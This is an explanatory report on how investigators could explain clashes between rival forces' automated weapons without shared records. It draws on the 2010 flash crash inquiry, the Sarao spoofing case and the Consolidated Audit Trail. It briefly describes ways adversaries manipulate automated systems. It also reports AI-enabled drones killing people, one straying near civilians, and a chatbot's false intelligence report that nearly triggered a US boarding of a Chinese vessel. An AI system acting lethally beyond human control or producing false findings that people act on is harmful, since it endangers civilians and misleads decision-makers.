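# Diagnosing interactions between opposing military systems without a shared audit trail

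## What has to be known to explain a clash between automated systems

Armed forces have automated some of the fastest tasks in combat, including detecting, classifying, jamming and sometimes shooting down incoming objects. When the automated systems of two rival forces meet, each responds to the other's actions, and they can fire shots that no commander on either side wanted. Such a clash is hard to explain afterwards because each force has only its own data, keeps it secret and has reasons to mislead.

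In a hypothetical clash, two patrol boats from rival states are on either side of a disputed sea boundary. Boat A's defensive system sends a drone closer to identify the other vessel. Boat B's system treats any drone within two kilometres as a possible attack, so it points its fire-control radar at the drone. A's software has a rule to jam that kind of radar, and does so. B's software has a rule that treats jamming as a sign that missiles will follow, so B opens fire. The exchange lasts four seconds. Each captain can honestly report that the other boat made the first hostile move. To explain why B fired, an investigator has to know what both systems detected, in what order they acted and which rules led from detection to action.

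In a stock market, a regulator can order every participant to hand over its data to build an audit trail, a time-ordered record of who did what that is complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct the sequence of events. A shared audit trail covers all parties to an event and is open to one investigator with authority over them. The encounter at sea would instead leave two one-sided records, each containing the data one party holds, including what its sensors saw of the other party. Boat A's record would include the radar beam that hit its drone, but not B's two-kilometre rule.

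Weapons that could behave like this already exist. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. *CNAS Primer on LAWS for UN Delegates* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015), a briefing on lethal autonomous weapon systems from the Center for a New American Security, counted more than 30 countries with defences of this type for bases and vehicles. A human supervisor watched those systems and could halt them, but a supervisor has little chance to do so in a four-second exchange.

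The clash between the boats was an interaction failure, a harmful outcome that arises from how two or more systems respond to each other, though each may work as designed. Velez-Green (2015) retells a harmless real case from bookselling in Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*. In 2011 one Amazon seller's program always set its price for a biology textbook at 1.27059 times a competitor's price, while the competitor's program always charged 0.9983 times the first seller's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.268, and the book passed $23.6 million even though neither program had broken down.

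### Other explanations for the same shots

B might instead have fired because of a malfunction, meaning that a component did not do what its designers built it to do. For example, its radar processor might have reported a missile where there was none. Or the cause might have been an operator's error, such as a crew member forgetting that the system was in automatic mode. According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), something like this probably happened to the crew of a US Patriot air-defence battery in 2003, shortly before it shot down an American fighter.

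The shots could also have been part of a deliberate attack. B's commander might have ordered them and blamed the software, or A might have provoked them. Scharre describes three ways an adversary can manipulate an automated system: hacking it, spoofing it (sending it false data) and "behavioral hacking" (exploiting its predictable behaviour). Behavioural hacking is the hardest to tell from an accidental interaction failure. Suppose A's officers had worked out the two-kilometre rule and sent the drone across the line to draw fire, so that they could blame B. Every movement at sea would be the same as in an accidental clash, so only evidence of what A's officers knew and intended would distinguish the two.

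Scharre defines a failure as a loss of effective control, in which the system no longer behaves as its human operator intends. This definition covers more than malfunctions. If B's captain wanted no fight, B's system failed in this sense even though it followed its programming exactly. An investigator may well have to weigh several causes together. In the Patriot case, Scharre finds both a false missile track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference, and poor design or training that left the crew unaware of what their next command would do.

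What a government does next depends on the finding. After a malfunction, engineers repair the software or the sensor. After an operator's error, the force retrains its crews. Neither remedy helps with an interaction failure, where the sensible response is to change the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when forces may fire. B might require a human decision before its system treats jamming as the start of an attack, and that change alone could stop the sequence of events. If the government concludes that the attack was deliberate, it may retaliate. The US Army corrected the Patriot's problems in equipment and training, but in that case the battery and the aircraft it hit belonged to the same country.

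Strategists sort escalation by intent. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. Deliberate escalation is intended by the state. Inadvertent escalation results from actions that the state did not expect to escalate the conflict, probably because they crossed a rival's threshold. Accidental escalation comes from mistaken or unauthorised actions. The clash between the patrol boats is closest to inadvertent escalation, except that the thresholds were lines of code that the other side had never seen. A rival government sees only the result and has to infer the intent. If it mistakes an accident for an attack, it may start a war that nobody wanted, and if it excuses a deliberate probe, it invites another. It may also have very little time to decide. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), US early-warning systems produced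 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, and officers had to assess each one before they could rule it out.

### Five requirements

To choose between these explanations with confidence, an investigator needs five things.

1. Records of both sides' actions. What A's sensors picked up of B is only a partial substitute for B's own log. A's drone can register a radar beam. It cannot register an order that B's captain gave on the bridge, or a radio warning that B sent and A's receiver missed.

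2. A common time scale. Clock error is the largest difference between a recorded time and true time. If A's clock error is *a* and B's is *b*, the two logs establish which of two events came first only when the recorded times differ by more than *a* + *b*. Suppose each clock is good to 50 milliseconds, and the logs put B's radar lock 80 milliseconds before A's jamming. The margin is 100 milliseconds, so the jamming may have come first, and the whole argument about who provoked whom may turn on that.

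3. Linkage keys. A linkage key is an identifier that separate records share and that shows they describe the same event. Rival forces have no reason to share one. A's log might show the loss of drone 7 while B's shows the destruction of track 0412. With one drone in the air the match is obvious. With forty, the investigator has to infer it from times and positions, both of which carry errors.

4. The decision logic on each side, meaning the rules, software or trained model that turned a system's inputs into its action. From the action logs an investigator can see that B fired after the jamming. Whether B fired because of the jamming is a question about its decision logic. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expect some weapons to adapt and learn in use, in which case the investigator needs the exact version that was running at the time. Even that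 may not be enough, since many AI-enabled weapons are black boxes, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out. Secrecy here has a sound military motive too: an opponent who can predict a system can exploit it.

5. A way to test counterfactuals. A counterfactual is what would have happened if one party had acted differently. Would B have fired if the drone had stayed three kilometres off? With the decision logic of both boats and a record of their inputs, an investigator could rerun the encounter in simulation and change that one fact. With only A's software, the investigator has to guess at B's replies.

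Counterfactuals about people are harder to test than counterfactuals about software, because investigators can in principle run software again. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer's warning of five American missiles to be false and reported a malfunction. Scharre writes that what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack "can only be surmised". A clash between machines is therefore easier to explain than a clash between people, provided that someone is allowed to have both programs.

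### Whether it has happened

Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 have so far yielded no confirmed case of escalation between two states' automated systems. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because two forces could have had such an exchange without publishing it or even recognising it. The fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 and the war on Iran in 2026 both deserve a closer search. The lack of confirmed cases may also be partly due to limited use. Automated air defences have existed since at least the 1980s, but forces have seldom used their automatic modes in combat, as Scharre said in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

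Autonomous weapons have now reportedly killed people. In 2017, Altmann and Sauer could still describe such weapons as not yet operational. According to a report made public in June 2026, drones in a Ukrainian test killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human oversight around mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the report as unconfirmed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz gives figures of ten drones in the swarm and at least two deaths. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) describes a group of drones that their makers had trained to find fuel canisters, and reports that one of the drones strayed from its path and exploded beside people running for shelter.

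Neither case is an interaction failure between rival systems, because no opposing machine responded. The Zaporizhzhia strike does, however, show how an inquiry proceeds with a one-sided record. *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (Rosenquist, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators and outside experts found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer in the wreckage. Working from that wreckage, they concluded that operators had sent the drone to the area and that its software had chosen the object to hit. Rosenquist says the drone struck a petrol station, while Moffett says it missed its target. Russian data on what the software had selected and the course it had set would do much to settle which account is right.

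The nearest thing to an AI-driven clash between major powers came in spring 2026, when US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. A CNN source said the mistake "almost started a war" (quoted in Ruberry, 2026, *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*). The fullest retelling of CNN's report is *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. According to Feng, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used the chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's manifest, then used AI to write a report on the findings. The report wrongly identified the cargo as parts of a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the error.

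This was one side's mistake, which people acted on and then corrected. No Chinese system responded. But if the boarding had gone ahead, China's record would have shown armed Americans on a Chinese ship and no trace of a chatbot, so Beijing would have had good reason to call the boarding deliberate.

### Where the "flash war" comparison came from

Writers on autonomous weapons had no military case to use, so they borrowed one from finance. A flash crash is a very fast fall and recovery in market prices that comes largely from the interaction of automated traders. In the standard example, US share prices lost nearly 10 percent within minutes on 6 May 2010. Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler presented that example to delegates at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in April 2015. They claimed only that complex autonomous systems can interact in ways nobody anticipated, and that in a crisis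 this could lead to escalation neither party wants.

The term "flash war" appeared the same week in the Defense One article by Velez-Green, a research intern at the same think tank. The article describes a cyber conflict in which country A breaks into country B's networks to steal information. B's defences automatically trace the intrusion and strike back, and A's defences do the same. The volume of attacks then exceeds preset limits, which widens the retaliation to new networks. Human intervention might not end the conflict, because whichever country stopped first would be exposed. Scharre also used the phrase in a 2018 article that CNAS (2018) excerpted.

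In his longer 2016 study, Scharre explained that rivalry makes such accidents more likely because competitors do not show each other their algorithms, information is incomplete and time is short. Altmann and Sauer imagined two swarms of armed drones close together in a crisis, each with software that must evade or counter-attack within a split second. A glint of sunlight or a sudden manoeuvre could set off an exchange of attacks. They argued that no one can test that encounter beforehand because the opposing swarms never train together. They limited the claim to conflicts in which both sides have such weapons.

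Altmann and Sauer insisted that the danger is more than theoretical, but the runaway interactions they cited, the Amazon textbook and the flash crash, were both civilian. CNA, a US research centre, judged in a later report that automated systems were likely to cause escalation. A paper on The Forge, an Australian Defence website, criticises that report's analysis as largely conceptual and lacking real cases. The mechanism is plausible and has real civilian examples, but how often it would operate between armed forces is unknown.

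All these writers were mainly interested in prevention, and they saw a difference between markets and war in this respect. After 2010 US regulators strengthened "circuit breakers", which halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. Scharre wrote that war has "no arbiter to call 'time out'", and Altmann and Sauer noted that states have no authority above them to enforce common rules. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes to address this with a treaty that would make every side's AI systems scale back offensive action once a measure of escalation, such as the growth in the number of combatants, passed a set level. But the rivals would first have to agree on the measurements, so they would need some of the shared data that an investigator lacks.

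The lack of an arbiter also makes diagnosis harder, because an authority that can stop trading can usually also demand the traders' records. But those powers don't guarantee agreement about what happened. By 2016, as Scharre noted, outside researchers were disputing the regulators' first account of the flash crash, and US prosecutors had charged a London trader with manipulating the market.

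## How regulators reconstructed the flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the steepest fall came first in the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. Investors can use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect a portfolio against a fall. It trades only on Globex, the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Globex keeps an order book, which is a list of unfilled buy and sell orders. A large sale uses up the buy orders at the best price, then those at the next price down, and so on. Traders call a market liquid when it can absorb large orders without much change in price.

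The times and prices below come from *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, and *The Flash Crash* (2010), a study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, economists working at or with one of those regulators. All times are New York time.

| Time (p.m.) | E-mini price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | A large investor's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts |
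| 2:40 | 1,113.00 | The decline begins to speed up sharply |
| 2:45:27 | 1,070.00, falling to 1,056.00 | Several traders sell 1,100 contracts within half a second, and the price drops 12.75 points |
| 2:45:28 | no trades | CME's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | Trading resumes |
| 2:45:38 | | A rapid rise begins |
| 3:06:00 | 1,123.75 | The price is almost back to its level at 2:32 |

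CME's software triggered the pause automatically, as it does when the next trades would push the E-mini's price more than six points in either direction. During the five-second pause, traders could still submit, change or cancel orders, and enough buyers arrived for trading to restart at nearly the same price.

Individual shares hit bottom later than the E-mini. Procter & Gamble fell from $62.52 at 2:00 p.m. to $39.37 at 2:47:15. When shares in the consultancy Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54, the E-mini had been rising for more than two minutes. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission told the Senate that the exchanges had cancelled the most extreme trades, which involved 326 securities (Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*).

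### What the regulators could demand

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares. Both could compel firms to hand over records, but the records they could get differed greatly in quality.

The CFTC can send a "special call" to any trader whose position is large enough to be reportable, which in the E-mini means 1,000 contracts. The trader must then supply any pertinent information about its positions, transactions or activities. CFTC staff sent these calls to more than 40 large traders and to dealers in swaps, which are private contracts that can track the same share indices. Within twelve days the staff had more than 25 gigabytes of data in over 307,000 files.

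They also had a better source than special calls, because CME gives the CFTC a record of every E-mini trade. The later journal version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, lists the record's fields: the buyer's account, the seller's account, the price, the quantity, the time to the nearest second, and a sequence number that orders trades within the same second. Another field shows which side accepted an order that was already waiting.

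This record easily met the first three of the five requirements for explaining a clash. Each entry covered both sides of a trade, so nobody had to match a buyer's log to a seller's. An order number linked the separate trades that filled one large order. Because a single exchange recorded every trade in sequence, investigators did not have to compare clocks to find out which came first. Gregg Berman, a senior SEC adviser who worked on the inquiry, said in his speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010) that the CFTC had assembled all the relevant futures data in "a few short weeks".

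Share trading was much harder to reconstruct because the same share could trade at the same moment on several exchanges, in about 32 private venues called dark pools, and inside more than 200 brokerage firms. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled 79 percent of the trading in its listed shares in 2005, but 25 percent by 2009. CFTC and SEC staff wrote that the process for creating and collecting data across all these places was "neither standardized nor fully automated". Each exchange chose the contents, item names and file layout of its own audit trail. A public feed carried all trades and the best available quotes, but it left out orders at less competitive prices, which made up the vast majority.

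Regulators also had trouble identifying investors. The exchanges' audit trails identified the broker that brought in an order but did not show what a particular investor had done. To find that out, the SEC had to send brokers "blue sheet" requests, and one investor might appear under different names at different brokers. The stock market therefore had records of most actions but often lacked a linkage key to connect those of a single investor.

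The volume of trading slowed the reconstruction. More than 17 million share trades took place between 2 and 3 p.m., and SEC staff expected to work through five to ten terabytes of data. Schapiro contrasted this with the crash of October 1987, when investigators could concentrate on one or two markets and still needed until the following January to report.

A dedicated SEC team spent three months on the share orders and didn't have them in a single database until mid-August. According to Berman, even lining up a quote with a trade price was very difficult, and people who knew the exchanges' systems warned that nobody could reconstruct trading down to the millisecond. The team therefore mostly added up the data minute by minute. Berman accepted that this might miss brief events but considered it more than enough for studying liquidity.

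He was probably right for that purpose, because minute-by-minute data can show whether buyers disappeared from the E-mini before they disappeared from the stock market. But the E-mini's last drop of 14 points took about a second, so such data is too coarse to show which of two firms reacted to the other. In May 2010, US regulators had something close to a shared audit trail for one futures contract and only pieces of one for the stock market. The SEC proposed a single record system for shares later that month.

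### What the reports of May and September established

The staffs published their preliminary report on 18 May. It established the times and sizes of the price moves and showed that share prices had followed the E-mini down and then back up. It also listed six working hypotheses but offered no firm explanation. Schapiro told senators two days later that the order of events did not reveal the trigger. A very large futures order might have set off the fall, or futures traders might simply have been the first to react to something else.

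CFTC staff had already noticed an unusual account. Nine of the ten most active accounts in the E-mini that hour both bought and sold. The tenth only sold, from about 2:32 to 2:51, and made up about 9 percent of trading in that period. The law generally barred the CFTC from giving further details about the trader, but the press and later researchers identified it as the fund manager Waddell & Reed. Staff did not yet blame this account. Berman explained that about half of its sales came after 2:45, when the price was already recovering, so the pattern of prices and volumes was not enough to show that the account had played a leading part in the crash.

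The staff were also considering other possible causes in May. One was an NYSE rule that slowed trading in a share after a sharp price move, which might have sent sell orders to exchanges with fewer buyers. Another was "self-help", which allows an exchange to stop sending orders to a rival that responds too slowly. Two exchanges had declared self-help against NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of the NYSE, shortly before 2:40.

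Interviews largely ruled out both suspected causes. From June to mid-August, teams of 20 or more SEC staff questioned trading firms, brokers, asset managers and exchanges, sometimes three or four a day. They asked each firm how it normally traded, what it had done that afternoon and why. The firms that had stopped buying said neither rule had caused them much trouble. They said they had pulled back because prices were moving too fast, they had reached their own risk limits, and they suspected their data might be wrong.

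These firms had an interest in presenting their withdrawal as prudence, but the prices support their account, because any firm confident in the data would have bought as prices fell. Procter & Gamble was down 23 percent one minute before it reached its low, when it was down 36 percent. Berman estimated that $25 million of buying at the higher price would have absorbed everything sellers offered in the next minute. The stock then rose by more than a quarter over the following five minutes.

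The final staff report, dated 30 September 2010, described the crash in two stages. Kirilenko and colleagues quote its main findings. The trader's selling program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". At first the sales were absorbed by high-frequency traders (firms whose programs trade very often and hold positions briefly), other short-term traders, longer-term buyers, and arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares elsewhere. By the time of the pause, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, and the waiting buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of that morning's level. Buyers then withdrew from many individual shares, which caused the second stage.

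A program that sells in proportion to trading volume can speed up its own selling. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, for example, the program tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If short-term traders then pass those contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the program doubles its sales to 3,600, although no new long-term buyer has appeared. Berman said the program sold faster than anyone might have expected because it had no limit on price or time, and that long-term buyers could not keep up.

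Waiting buy orders in the E-mini fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 at 2:40 p.m. Few traders anticipated the crash because the orders they could observe, those nearest the current price, stayed steady through most of the afternoon. CFTC staff found no sign of a significant system malfunction, so on this account the crash was an interaction failure.

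### What 15,000 accounts showed

The second-by-second analysis behind the September report came from Kirilenko and co-authors. They took every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and sorted the accounts by behaviour, because E-mini traders have no official labels such as "market maker". Kirilenko and colleagues used these tests in their December 2010 draft:

| Category | Accounts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | Pass both tests for intermediaries and rank in the top 7 percent by number of trades |
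| Intermediaries | 179 | Holdings stay within 1.5 percent of their end-of-day level, and the final position is at most 5 percent of the account's daily volume |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | End the day with net purchases of at least 15 percent of their volume |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | End the day with net sales of at least 15 percent of their volume |
| Small traders | 6,880 | Trade no more than nine contracts |
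| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | All remaining accounts |

"Fundamental" here means only that an account built up a position in one direction, as a pension fund might. The test does not show why the owner traded.

Between 2:30 and 3:00 that afternoon, trading in the E-mini ran at about ten times its usual level. The account data showed that much of this was the same few firms trading with one another. A chart of prices and volumes would have been misleading, because high volume normally suggests that buyers are plentiful. The 16 high-frequency accounts traded more than 1.45 million contracts that day, nearly a third of the total, but rarely held more than 3,000 at once. They bought from the fundamental sellers, soon sold again, and passed contracts rapidly among themselves in what the authors call a "hot potato" effect.

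Regulators also used the categories to measure the shortage of buyers. During the 13 minutes of decline, fundamental sellers sold over 80,000 contracts more than they bought, about 15 times their net selling in the same minutes of the previous three days. Fundamental buyers took only about 50,000. Opportunistic traders filled most of the gap, probably while selling shares to offset their purchases. High-frequency traders could not have filled it without abandoning their usual strategy of keeping holdings small.

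If the draft picked out intermediaries by their small holdings on the day of the crash, it would have excluded any firm that had bought heavily to support the market, making its finding that intermediaries held little partly true by definition. In the published version, Kirilenko and colleagues chose the high-frequency traders and the slower intermediaries, now called market makers, only by their behaviour on 3 to 5 May. The main result held, as the two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts net from 3 to 6 May, compared with a selling program of 75,000.

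The published version also compares each group's holdings with the price, second by second. High-frequency traders tended to buy in the same second as prices rose and sell in the same second as they fell. This relationship did not change when the market collapsed, although the market makers' did. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the market makers kept theirs until after the pause.

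Prices alone could not have shown any of this. The evidence rules out the simple charge that high-frequency programs suddenly turned against the market, but it is less clear about cause. The draft concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The published version draws no causal conclusions from comparing their trading with prices, because each influences the other. In data timestamped to the second, a firm that sells because the price is falling looks the same as one whose selling makes the price fall.

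### The dispute over cause

When the agencies released the September report, their chairmen said it "identifies what happened" (Gensler and Schapiro (2010), in *Statement by CFTC Chairman Gensler and SEC Chairman Schapiro*). Critics soon disputed its central claim. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the large seller had never submitted "marketable" orders, which trade immediately at a price already available. If the seller's program had only posted offers and waited for buyers, it would be harder to argue that it had pushed the price down.

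Menkveld and Yueshen could check this because they obtained Waddell & Reed's trading records. In their study, also called *The Flash Crash*, they combined those records with order-book data sampled every 25 milliseconds. They found that half of the sell orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, and half were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. One side's private records settled a factual question that outsiders had argued over using public data.

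Menkveld and Yueshen accept the large order's role in the crash and add a reason why it did so much damage. Arbitrageurs normally link markets by buying from a large seller in one and quickly reselling in others (Menkveld 2017). If they stop, the seller can sell only to buyers in its own market. Menkveld and Yueshen used price gaps between markets as a sign that this link had weakened. They compared the E-mini with SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share, and found that the link broke at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, they reported the same pattern among individual stocks, where those that lost the link first were also the first to crash. This order of events fits their explanation, and they call their evidence "suggestive", but something else could have both driven away the arbitrageurs and pushed prices down.

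In April 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. In its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), the CFTC accused him of spoofing, or placing orders with no intention of trading so that others misjudge supply or demand. According to prosecutors, his program typically placed 600 contracts at each of four prices some way above the market, 2,400 in all. When it announced the case, the CFTC (2015) alleged that this conduct had contributed to the market conditions behind the crash. Terrence Hendershott, an expert for the government, supported the allegation with a statistical analysis that linked order imbalances of this kind to later price falls.

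The case against Sarao took five years to appear, although the CFTC had the futures data within weeks. Hagens Berman, a law firm, says that its client, a whistleblower, prompted the case. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have found Sarao's pattern because their data contained only completed trades, and spoofing consists of orders that the trader hopes will never be executed.

Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in a proposed settlement of the civil case he admitted the CFTC's allegations (CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16*). Those allegations included manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010 (FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*). The court then ordered him to pay a penalty of about $25.7 million and give up $12.9 million in gains, and permanently banned him from trading (CFTC's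 *Release Number 7486-16*).

Sarao's settlement ended the civil case, but it is weak evidence about the cause of the crash. He could testify to what he had intended, but he had no special knowledge of how thousands of other traders and programs had responded to his orders. Because he settled, the government never had to prove the link between his orders and the crash at trial.

In *The Flash Crash*, a third paper of that name, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested the link with the finest-grained data yet. They bought CME's record of E-mini orders at the ten best prices on each side, stamped to the millisecond, and combined it with Nasdaq's record of orders for SPY and a record of SPY trades on all public exchanges. Unlike Kirilenko's data, these records included orders that nobody accepted. However, they came from market feeds that do not identify traders, so Aldrich and colleagues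 could see an imbalance but not whose orders had caused it.

In the half hour before the crash, sell orders far outnumbered buy orders at prices some way from the market, as one would expect if Sarao was spoofing, while the orders closest to the market looked fairly balanced. The researchers then used data from 34 trading days in 2010 and 2011 to measure how well such imbalances predicted price changes over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 sell contracts at the prices Sarao favoured was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent), or no more than about 0.02 after allowing for knock-on effects over about two minutes. The E-mini had lost some 500 basis points, around 25,000 times as much. When the researchers left out 6 May, the five-second link at those prices was no longer statistically significant.

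Aldrich and colleagues concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao's orders. They preferred the regulators' original explanation of a nervous market and a badly executed large order. Their analysis is strong evidence that orders like his have little effect on an average day, but weaker evidence about 6 May, when buyers were unusually scarce and a small effect might have mattered more than usual.

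Aldrich and colleagues measured how quickly orders for SPY on Nasdaq's computers in New Jersey responded when the E-mini price changed in Chicago. The delay was normally seven or eight milliseconds, and light needs almost four to cover the distance. Such a measurement had seemed out of reach when the SEC did its work, but it was possible because both exchanges set their clocks by GPS. The normal response continued right up to the pause. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right that arbitrage had broken down a minute earlier, a communications failure cannot explain the breakdown. Aldrich and colleagues conjecture that arbitrageurs had bought so many E-minis as the price fell that they reached their position limits.

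### No way to run the day again

Analysts never obtained most of the decision logic behind the trading. They knew the 9 percent rule in the large seller's program, and the government's filings described how Sarao's program worked. For the other accounts, they had records of actions and, for some firms, an interview about the reasons for them. Aldrich and colleagues say that analysts lacked specifications for the algorithms active that day and could not replicate the human traders' strategies.

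Without those algorithms, nobody could replay the afternoon with one trader removed to see what would have changed. The closest thing to a test of the large order was a sale at least as large that the same investor had made within the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. This suggests that the method of selling mattered, but the two days also differed in other ways, including the worries about Greek government debt that had unsettled markets since the morning of 6 May.

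Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation with two high-frequency traders and a third agent representing everyone else in the market. It can produce a flash crash when too few long-term traders remain. This shows that their explanation could be right, but doesn't confirm it, because they wrote the rules for all three agents and acknowledge that other models might fit.

The cause of the recovery is also open to dispute. Many accounts credit the five-second pause, but Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some SPY trades had been reaching the public feed with growing delays since about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to mark those trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because of the pause, because they could now recognise the stale prices, or because the pause gave the data time to catch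 up. Aldrich and colleagues had not yet determined whether the delays had any effect or were only a symptom of heavy trading.

Their defense of Sarao has a similar gap. If some firms' algorithms looked for imbalances deep in the order book and those signals drove other traders out of the market, his orders could have mattered in a way that average price effects would not show. They concede that nobody can disprove this after the event.

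## How the Consolidated Audit Trail links records across markets

The SEC ordered a permanent shared audit trail because of its difficulties with share data in 2010. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of orders and trades in US shares and listed options, which are exchange-traded contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. Exchanges and brokers report to it daily. Software joins their reports so a regulator can follow an order from the customer who placed it to the trade that filled it.

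The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* gives 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash, as the date the SEC proposed the underlying rule. Audit trails already existed for parts of the market. To settle SEC proceedings, the operators of the Nasdaq market had agreed in 1996 to build one for its shares, and several options exchanges had agreed in 2000 to build another. But combining these sources was slow and "prone to error", according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

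Rule 613, which the SEC adopted in 2012, required the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises brokers, to design and run the Consolidated Audit Trail together. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and on 15 July 2024 the exchanges and FINRA reported that the system was fully in place. They, rather than the government, own it jointly through a company called CAT LLC, and a FINRA subsidiary, FINRA CAT, operates it.

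### One order from broker to exchange

Suppose a customer of broker A wants to buy 1,000 shares of Procter & Gamble. A passes the order to broker B, and B sends it to an exchange, where 600 shares trade before the customer cancels the rest. The table shows the main reports, with fictional identifiers.

| Event | Who reports it | Identifiers in the report |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts the customer's order | Broker A | Account F88, order A17 |
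| A sends the order to B | Broker A | Order A17, handover R5 |
| B receives it | Broker B | Handover R5, order B02 |
| B sends it to the exchange | Broker B | Order B02, handover R9 |
| The exchange receives it | Exchange | Handover R9, order X31 |
| 600 shares trade | Exchange | Order X31 and the seller's order, Y60 |
| The customer cancels the other 400 | A, B and the exchange | Orders A17, B02 and X31 |

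Each report also gives the time, and the reports of new orders include terms such as the price, the quantity and any special instructions.

No single identifier appears in every report, and Broker A and the exchange have never seen each other's identifiers, A17 and X31. But each report shares an identifier with the next, so software can trace the order from A17 to R5, then to B02, and so on to X31. It then attaches one code, the CAT-Order-ID, to all the reports. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain".

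The handover identifiers R5 and R9 are linkage keys. The sender and the receiver both report each key to the database, which costs more than a single report but exposes mistakes. If B wrote R6 instead of R5, A's report of sending an order would have no matching report of its receipt. A group representing high-frequency trading firms has asked the SEC to drop duplicate reports of orders sent to exchanges. In April 2026 the SEC asked the industry whether reports from one side only would be less accurate. It had already accepted one-sided reports for some order instructions, because many senders had no record of those instructions in their own books.

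Regulators also need to connect the orders of an investor who uses several brokers. Each broker gives an account its own permanent code, so a person with accounts at three brokers has three unrelated codes. Each broker also converts the customer's social security number into another value and sends only that value to a separate, secure database. Software there converts it again into a CAT Customer ID, which is the same for that customer at every broker. A regulator can then follow one person's trading without knowing who the person is.

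The SEC had no such key in 2010. Even now the method is less reliable for foreign customers, who may show different identity documents to different brokers and so receive several codes.

Linked records show the order of some events without timestamps, since one firm cannot receive an order before another sends it. For unconnected orders at different firms, regulators have to compare timestamps. Under the SEC's latest proposal, from November 2026, most business clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Clocks used only for manual order events and for allocating completed trades among accounts could be off by up to a second. Firms would check their clocks before the market opened and again during the day, and keep logs of the checks for at least three years. Two firms' clocks could both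 meet the 50-millisecond limit and still differ by up to 100 milliseconds, more than ten times the delay with which share orders in New Jersey followed Chicago prices in 2010.

Firms must submit each day's reports by 8 a.m. the next day, and FINRA CAT tells them about errors by noon. Corrections are due by 8 a.m. on the third day after the trade. Regulators can use the raw reports starting at 8 a.m. on the second day and the corrected, linked version starting at 8 a.m. on the sixth. In 2010 the SEC's team took about three months to do the same job.

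### If 6 May 2010 happened again

If the flash crash happened again, SEC staff would have every reported order for Procter & Gamble or SPY within a week, including cancelled ones. They could see which investors had stopped buying, and when, before interviewing anyone. They could also look for spoofing in shares, which they cannot detect from blue sheets because those cover only completed trades.

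But the trail does not cover futures, where the 2010 fall began. The large seller's contracts and Sarao's orders would be in the futures market's separate records. The gap would matter most for the arbitrageurs, because their E-mini purchases and share sales would be in different sets of records with no common customer code to join them. Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation of the crash depends on when those firms stopped trading between the two markets. To test it, investigators would have to identify the firms and match their accounts themselves.

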